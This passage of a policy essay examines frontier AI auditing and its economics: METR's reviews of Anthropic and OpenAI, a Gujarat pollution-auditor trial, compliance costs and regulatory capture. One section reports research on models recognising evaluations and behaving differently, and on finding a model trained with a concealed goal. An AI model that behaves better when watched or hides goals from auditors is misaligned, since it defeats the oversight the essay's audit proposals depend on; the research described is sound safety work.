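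The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was too much for them to read. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. About 5% of the attackers had been copies of the same model. The analysis agents made errors, such as missing a large amount of data, and in one case did not make clear that an act was malicious. The investigators did not catch any of them lying but were not confident that they would have. An auditor could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if the developer were willing to let its transcripts leave the company.

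### How much the company controls

The terms of METR's reviews have varied widely. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 shortly before its September release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one section of Anthropic's August risk report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a continuing arrangement with a METR team. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

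| Review in 2026 | What METR could use | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | Transcripts, the message board and interviews, over six days | Redact non-public information |
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days of testing | Review and edit it, with METR's approval |
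| Misalignment section of the risk report, October | The internal report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information |
| Continuing team, announced in October | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Redact narrow categories set in advance; no veto |

The last arrangement is clearly the best for readers, because METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic offered the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

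*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and would fail the independence rules that accountants must follow. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research center that hosts some of them. The article is right about METR's authority, as the dropped compute check shows. Its charge about independence is harder to reconcile with METR's two sharp published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports. But friendly relations can affect what an evaluator chooses to investigate as well as what it writes. METR acknowledges that it made some of its decisions about the OpenAI report partly because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

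### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike METR, which depends on companies for access, most commercial auditors depend on them for money. The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

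The economists randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. The environmental regulator allowed them to assign each of these plants an auditor at random, with a fixed fee paid from a central fund. Technical staff then went back to some plants without warning the auditors and repeated a share of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. The other plants kept the old system.

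Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported honestly only under the new one, so the false reports were caused by the incentives rather than a lack of skill.

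The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the ones the regulator was likely to punish.

Illinois will have developers choose and pay their own auditors, which copies the most important feature of the old Gujarat system. The pressure to please a client could be worse in frontier AI, where an auditor with five clients loses a fifth of its business if one leaves. This is good evidence for having the government assign auditors, as California's AB 1 would.

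The repeat measurements will be harder to copy in AI audits. An inspector can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a comparable reading. A second auditor at an AI company could confirm the date of a test or rerun it on a saved copy of the model, but could not easily recheck a judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable. The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show how well random assignment would work without the repeat measurements.

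### New York City's missing hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different sexes and races. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that the tool is in use.

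For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers broke the law, so they called their result "null compliance." The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Officials would have to look inside the company to find out.

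The city has not checked compliance thoroughly. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Frontier AI laws should avoid the worst of this. They cover about a dozen companies instead of many thousands of employers, so a missing report would be obvious. Revenue is easier to establish than how much a manager relies on software. Training compute falls between the two, because the company calculates it and outsiders can only estimate it. The Illinois penalties are also much larger than New York City's, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

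The lesson about enforcement from the hiring audits applies almost completely to AI safety audits. If nobody in the Illinois attorney general's office can tell a serious audit from a superficial one, companies will learn that a superficial one is enough. Everyone also knew which numbers to calculate for the hiring audits, which isn't true of AI safety audits.

### Models that can recognize a test

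Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI models can behave differently during tests even if nobody programmed them to, because test questions often look artificial.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognize evaluations in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

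When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, though recognizing a test does not prove that a model will behave worse outside it. Auditors need access to a model's weights to repeat that kind of experiment, not just the ability to send it questions. They can also examine records of real use, which is roughly how researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests, by measuring its cars on the road.

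A different experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors' access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Four teams are too few to measure success rates, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

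Audits can miss rare failures even when a model can't recognize that it is being tested. If an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day would fail 10,000 times daily. Auditors can do better by concentrating on the most dangerous situations, but they have to guess what those are.

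### Findings that go stale

On November 5, METR published its view of the models Anthropic had on July 15, 113 days earlier. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. If the company was improving its models twice as fast as before, those 113 days brought as much progress as about seven and a half months used to.

Audit findings about how a company works stay current longer than findings about one model. If an audit finds that managers routinely skip biology tests, that will probably hold for the next model too. An auditor could set each finding about dangerous abilities to expire when the developer retrains the model or gives it important new tools, or when the model exceeds a set score on a quick test. Someone would still have to check whether any of these had happened. The quick tests also become less useful over time, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving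 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### No agreed standard of safety

Anthropic described a figure of 1.97 as less than 2, while METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. Both descriptions were arithmetically correct, but no outside standard specified how to treat a result so close to the threshold, how much uncertainty to allow for, or what the company should do once it reached the threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

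In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, auditors continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and says the most advanced ones should reach the second level soon.

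The evaluation of Mythos 5.1 seems to belong at the bottom of this scale because it involved only ten days of testing and relied heavily on company data. METR's 11-week review at Anthropic went much deeper, but a company determined to mislead could still have withheld records. No existing review comes close to the top level.

Labels like these would help a customer or legislator tell a brief test from a serious investigation when a company calls both an "audit," but they wouldn't settle how much danger is acceptable. Even if an audit proved that a model gives novices a small amount of help with a pathogen, people would still disagree about whether to release it.

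### Are there enough auditors for 2028?

METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, or 0.6 of a working year, to answer one question. If auditing a whole safety framework takes six to ten times as much work, and Illinois law covers ten companies, the state's audits would need about 40 to 60 full-time people. Continuous verification of the five largest developers, as in the FRONTIER Act, might add 60 more if each developer had a team of 12, twice the size of METR's at Anthropic. These are rough guesses, and the total depends as much on the number of companies covered as on the work per company. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* also stresses the choice of how many companies to cover.

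There are probably enough people to do the Illinois audits. Much of the work is comparing records with promises, and accounting and security firms already have people who can do that. Anthropic has hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. Perhaps a third of the auditors, 15 to 20 people, would need to understand frontier models well enough to tell whether a test was any good. Specialist groups such as METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, could probably provide these people, with help from universities.

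A shortage of auditors looks likely if the country also adopts continuous verification. The same few specialists already test models before release and investigate incidents, and AI companies want to hire them. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work, but in a field this small, a colleague with no such connection isn't always available. Former employees of the companies know the systems best, but many of them own shares that would disqualify them under the Illinois rules.

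Training could add auditors fairly quickly if audit teams combined a few model specialists with experienced financial, security and biosafety auditors. The voluntary audits that six companies have promised the White House would give such teams a year of practice before 2028. The teams would also need money for computing. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days, and an auditor that depends on its client for that much computing is less independent than it appears from its fee arrangement.

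Accreditation is less developed. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organizations that certify how companies manage AI. It does not test whether an auditor can get a model to show a dangerous ability. A better examination could follow the hidden-objective experiment by giving each applicant a model with several planted faults and counting how many they find. The examiners would have to keep changing the faults, or applicants would learn to look for the old ones.

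Accreditation also needs someone to inspect the auditors' later work. American financial auditing has had such a body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, since 2002. The profession has detailed rules and more than a century of experience, yet in 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board partly targets risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

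Public evaluators could do the same job for AI. If there were ten audits a year, rechecking a fifth of them would mean two repeat audits, which even CAISI could manage with a modest increase in staff. Public evaluators could also write test questions, keep them secret so that no developer trains on them, and lend them to private auditors. If the law let them demand records, they could complete checks that a company had called off, such as the one on how Anthropic uses its computing power.

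## Do these rules entrench large developers?

The Illinois audit requirement covers both Google and a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue. Google would hardly notice the bill, while the smaller company might have to hire fewer engineers to pay it. Critics of frontier AI rules expect this kind of difference to protect the leaders. A rule could do so in at least five ways:

- Compliance may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
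- A wait for approval may use up a newcomer's cash before it has anything to sell.
- Officials may favor companies they know.
- Large companies may shape the standards to fit what they already do.
- A newcomer may grow past a threshold and suddenly owe everything that a giant owes.

Compliance costs and release delays can occur separately. The Illinois audit, for example, doesn't delay any release, while a license could delay one for months even if applying were free.

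### What $5 million a year means at different sizes

Suppose complying with a frontier AI law costs every developer $5 million a year in audit fees, staff time and record-keeping. The table compares this with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, which is roughly $320 million at $4 per chip-hour.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | Share if the law exempts companies up to $500 million | One 10^26 training run as a share of revenue |
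|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% | 64% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0 | 64% |
| $50 million | 10% | 0 | 640% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays 100 times the share of revenue that the largest pays. That is a serious handicap, and critics are right to object to any rule that imposes it. An exemption reduces the smallest company's bill to zero and gives it a slight advantage over the largest.

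The exemption moves the problem to companies just above the line. A company whose revenue rises from $500 million to $501 million takes in $1 million more but owes a $5 million bill. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $25 million in sales above the line to cover the bill. A slow-growing company might prefer to stay below the line. But a company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $525 million in less than four weeks, so it would gain nothing by staying below.

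Comparing an audit's cost with revenue can also exaggerate the burden. The original FRONTIER Act could require annual audits of a developer with just over $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year. A $5 million audit would cost 30% of that yearly revenue. But the requirement would apply only if the developer had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in those three years, so the audit would cost at most 1.5% of its average yearly spending. Investors who have already put in $1 billion can probably cover that.

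### Estimates for the AI laws themselves

Nobody has good figures for what the frontier AI laws cost. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate how much work a developer would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act, which still required outside audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, even the highest estimate comes to about $560,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

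Hours guessed by language models are weak evidence, and these estimates probably leave out most of the auditor's fee. Official numbers aren't much better. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's AI order. The department expected 5,000 hours of work a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart worries that lawmakers underestimate these costs, but he describes all such estimates, including his own, as "heroic."

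The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs. The group, which wanted stricter rules, priced the toughest draft of the EU's requirements for general-purpose models. Its estimate included an outside evaluation, a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management, and a team of five working on internal tests for three months or more. The total was about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and about €1.4 million for one trained with 100 times as much compute.

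Compliance therefore behaves like a fixed cost, since it less than doubled while compute rose a hundredfold. As a share of total investment, it fell from 1.34% to 0.07%. The Future Society concluded that the cost was negligible for both models, but it assumed, in estimating investment, that developers buy their chips and pay a large staff for a year. A start-up that rented chips at $4 an hour could do the smaller training run for about $3.2 million, and compliance would add more than a quarter to that. At 10^26 FLOP, where the American laws begin to apply, compliance would add about 0.5%.

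A thorough audit could cost more than any of these estimates. If auditing a whole safety framework takes four to six people a year, at $500,000 each including overheads, the auditor's bill would be $2 million to $3 million. The developer would also need staff to answer questions and find records. The illustrative $5 million is therefore high but plausible for a serious audit.

### Small companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

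Financial auditing has a longer record. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal controls, such as rules on who can approve a payment, and requires an outside auditor to check their assessment.

The costs fell much more heavily on small companies. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. Those fees cover the whole audit, so the act caused only part of the difference. Still, the pattern is similar to the $5 million example, where a company just above the Illinois line pays about 1% of its revenue and one ten times as large pays 0.1%.

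Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million in shares held by outside investors, which let economists compare similar companies on either side of the line. Peter Iliev found in 2010 that compliance made reported earnings more cautious, which was one aim of the law, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies. In 2009, Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that some companies below the line tried to stay there by investing less, paying out more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares held by outsiders.

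In 2010, Congress permanently exempted small companies from the outside auditor's check. The research supports exempting them, but it also shows that a sharp threshold can discourage growth. That effect should be weaker in frontier AI because the Illinois threshold is much higher and the companies near it are usually growing fast. A developer would also find it harder to stay under the threshold by holding down its sales than a small public company would by buying back some shares.

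### Europe's data-protection law

Regulation can also help incumbents by changing what customers buy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on May 25, 2018, restricts how companies collect and share personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied its effect on companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services.

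The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which outside suppliers each site contacted. One week after enforcement began, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

Small suppliers lost the most. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The index rose by 17% for all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising suppliers. When a site that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

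By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising was still about 6% more concentrated. The early change is the more reliable finding because three-quarters of the drop in suppliers came within days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to explain because websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law, there was no good group of unaffected sites to compare them with, and regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement might have made the increase in concentration last.

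The study is a warning for AI because concentration increased through websites' choices, not through consumers refusing consent. A hospital might likewise prefer an audited model from a well-known company to an exempt one from a start-up. But regulators could penalize a website under the GDPR for how its suppliers handled data, whereas the Illinois law has no penalty for a hospital that chooses an unaudited model. The GDPR also applied to small suppliers, while the Illinois law exempts developers below its threshold. An exempt start-up that was losing customers to audited competitors could pay for a limited voluntary audit.

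### Delay and official discretion

Waiting for approval can cost a newcomer far more than an audit. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month and has no product until the government approves its first model. A 90-day review would cost it about $60 million, 12 times the yearly compliance cost in the example. An incumbent would lose sales too, but it could keep selling its previous model.

Entrenchment is a good reason to worry about licensing in particular. A license with a high threshold would spare most start-ups, but the ones it covered would be those most likely to challenge the leading developers. A firm deadline for officials to decide, after which the model could go on sale anyway, would limit the delay but also weaken their power to block it.

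Official discretion can work against large companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's restrictions applied to Anthropic, a leading developer, while smaller developers faced no review. A president could just as easily favor a small company with good political connections. But a large company is more likely to have lobbyists who can find out what officials want, and it can survive months of litigation that might bankrupt a start-up. Published criteria and written reasons would help small developers most, because they have few other ways to learn the rules.

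### Influence over standards

Officials writing an AI standard need advice from people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies the standard will cover. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly and a few rich companies know far more about it than their regulators do.

A company can benefit from rules modeled on its own practices without asking for anything improper. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If regulators later used that framework as their model, OpenAI would have to change almost nothing, while a rival with an equally safe but different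 system might have to reorganize. Regulators could avoid this by specifying the result they want, such as model weights that a skilled outside team can't steal in a test, and letting each company decide how to achieve it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a single central regulator. It warns that such a regulator could face pressure not only from AI companies but also from doctors, lawyers, schools and media companies that want to protect their own work from AI. Private governance may be harder for those groups to capture, but the pollution auditors in Gujarat show that private inspectors can end up serving the companies that pay them.

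### Who supports what

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Anthropic told WIRED that the bill would set a baseline "that every leading AI developer is expected to meet." In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News said this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments.

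Much of the rest of the industry opposed the Illinois bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress fought it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. CCIA objected to the audits in particular in its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). Bos (2026) told lawmakers on NetChoice's behalf, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that the audit requirement was "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline." That seems too strong for the law as signed, which gives large developers until 2028 and covers so few of them that auditors could probably do the work.

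These trade groups also speak for large companies. The Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Partners may not agree with every letter the group sends, but the dispute clearly wasn't between large companies in favor and small ones against.

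Investors campaigned harder in New York. Andreessen Horowitz and other technology groups opposed the RAISE Act, and one industry group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The political action committee Leading the Future then announced that it would target the bill's author, Alex Bores, in his campaign for Congress, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025). The committee's early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, although OpenAI has publicly supported safety laws.

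Most of the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in would have no obligations under these laws today. But the firm makes most of its money from the few start-ups that become very large, so it has a reason to oppose rules that apply only to large companies.

Open-source developers in the AI Alliance, whose founding members include IBM and Meta, argued instead that the RAISE Act would lead publishers of open models to bar New York companies from using them. New Yorkers would then have to pay for closed models or use outdated ones. This fear was reasonable when New York was acting alone. It is less convincing now that three large states have similar laws, because a publisher that excluded all three would lose a large part of the American market.

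*RTFB the RAISE Act*, which supports the act, found that the act would impose little cost and bind only a handful of major companies. *RTFB* fairly describes who would have to comply, but gives little weight to the effects on people who build on those companies' models.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

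The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Anthropic's draft would also prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or defining what counts as a safe model. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

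Under the draft, a federal judge deciding whether to block a model would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluator's, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

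Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

The usual charge of entrenchment does not fit the draft well. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more newcomers than the state laws do, but self-certified audits would cost them little. Its limits on government power would protect a start-up as well as Anthropic. The draft's main flaw is that it requires too little of large developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved after the government shut down its models in June without detailed reasons. But a law could guard against shutdowns like that without making dangerous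 models so hard to stop.

### When an incumbent's support amounts to capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. A large company's support for a rule doesn't meet this test on its own, though people often treat it as proof of capture. The rule may serve the public interest, and even a bad rule doesn't qualify if officials wrote it without the industry's help.

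Researchers interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars. The other thought AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to be building such barriers.

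The second reason no longer holds, since leading developers now have billions of dollars in revenue to protect. Seventeen interviews are also too few to show how common a view is, and the researchers chose people partly for convenience. But the study is useful for the range of motives it describes. Companies may support a rule because they believe in it, because it embarrasses a competitor or because they already comply. A former congressional staffer described the last motive as a way to make competitors "be operating at that level."

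That motive could explain some of the support for SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks and invite outside evaluators, so complying with the law takes them less extra work than it takes a large rival that does neither. But the law burdens other incumbents more than newcomers, which are exempt, and requiring a careless large company to do more testing may benefit the public. To show regulatory capture, a critic would need to identify something in the law that harms the public and trace it to the companies' lobbying.

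The removal of audits from New York's RAISE Act is a better candidate for capture. NYU Stern's center reports that lawmakers dropped the requirement after months of negotiations that industry strongly influenced. People could reasonably call that capture or good lawmaking, depending on whether they think the audits would have served the public. Anthropic's draft can't count as capture unless some version of it becomes policy.

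Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think the industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024, though many worried about its influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe that influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Both studies raise concerns that go well beyond the strict licensing that critics had in mind in 2023.

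### Compute costs already concentrate the market

Defenders reply that a company able to train a frontier model can afford an audit, and the figures support them. One 10^26 training run costs 64% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 6.4% for a company ten times as large, a gap of almost 58 percentage points. The audit adds 0.9 points to that gap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a lower estimate of about $100 million for such a run, but the gap from training alone would still be 18 points, 20 times the gap from the audit.

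The rules also affect few companies. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was written for an expected 5 to 15 developers at any time, according to interface, a European think tank. That range looked reasonable when about 33 models were above the EU threshold, but it will become too low as training gets cheaper.

Falling training costs also weaken the defenders' reply. A $5 million compliance bill adds 1.6% to the cost of a $320 million training run. If cheaper chips cut the cost of the same run to $32 million, the bill would add 16%. A revenue exemption would still protect small developers, but the EU's main test doesn't include one.

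The fact that few companies compete at the frontier doesn't justify rules that would reduce competition further. Losing one promising newcomer matters more in a market with a handful of companies than in one with hundreds. Existing concentration at the frontier also doesn't justify rules without a compute threshold, such as a requirement to pay for scraped text, which could affect small developers that never train a large model.

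### Designs that limit entrenchment

Lawmakers could increase a company's duties gradually as it grows. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive audits, each costing more than the last. A company just above the Illinois threshold might have a minimal audit for its first two years and a fuller one after that. But a small company with a dangerous model could then get the least thorough audit. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by basing record-keeping and governance duties on a company's size, and basing safety tests on what its models can do.

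Fines could also grow with the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the earlier SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with ten times the revenue. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $320 million on a training run could have owed $32 million for a first violation.

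Thresholds need regular adjustment so that they don't gradually cover companies of ordinary size. The original FRONTIER Act would make officials review its compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but the U.S. House of Representatives text would let them only raise the thresholds. This protects newcomers from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. However, if more efficient methods made smaller models dangerous, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the compute threshold. A better rule would let officials lower that threshold if they published evidence of a specific danger, but still let them only raise the revenue threshold.

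Companies also save money when one audit satisfies several governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard if that standard requires equally rigorous audits. This helps a company with a small legal staff most, because a large one can more easily prepare a separate report for each state.

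For audits, the best remedy is probably a fund that all covered companies pay into in proportion to their revenue. Suppose ten companies with combined revenue of $100 billion each need a $5 million audit. A levy of 0.05% would raise the $50 million. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay $300,000, and one with $30 billion would pay $15 million. A public body could then choose the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat with the environmental regulator's permission. Illinois already charges large developers for part of its agency's costs, so it has a way to collect the money. Large companies would complain that they were paying for their competitors' audits, and lawmakers would have to keep them from using their contributions to influence the fund.

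None of these measures would do much about the cost of training, which is the larger barrier. SB 53 created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though building it depends on state funding. Switzerland's Apertus shows that universities can train a serious model on a public machine. At DeepSeek's efficiency, about 3,700 chips could complete a run at the EU threshold every three months, and the computing time for each run would cost about $32 million at commercial prices. Access to a public cluster of that size would help a newcomer far more than a free audit would.

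A public cluster that size would still take two and a half years to complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP, so it would support research and smaller models more than competition at the frontier. If officials gave most of the cluster's time to start-ups with well-connected investors, they would repeat the favoritism that critics fear from licensing. An open competition judged by outside scientists would be slower but fairer, and the state could require winners to meet the same security and testing rules as a private developer running a model of that size.
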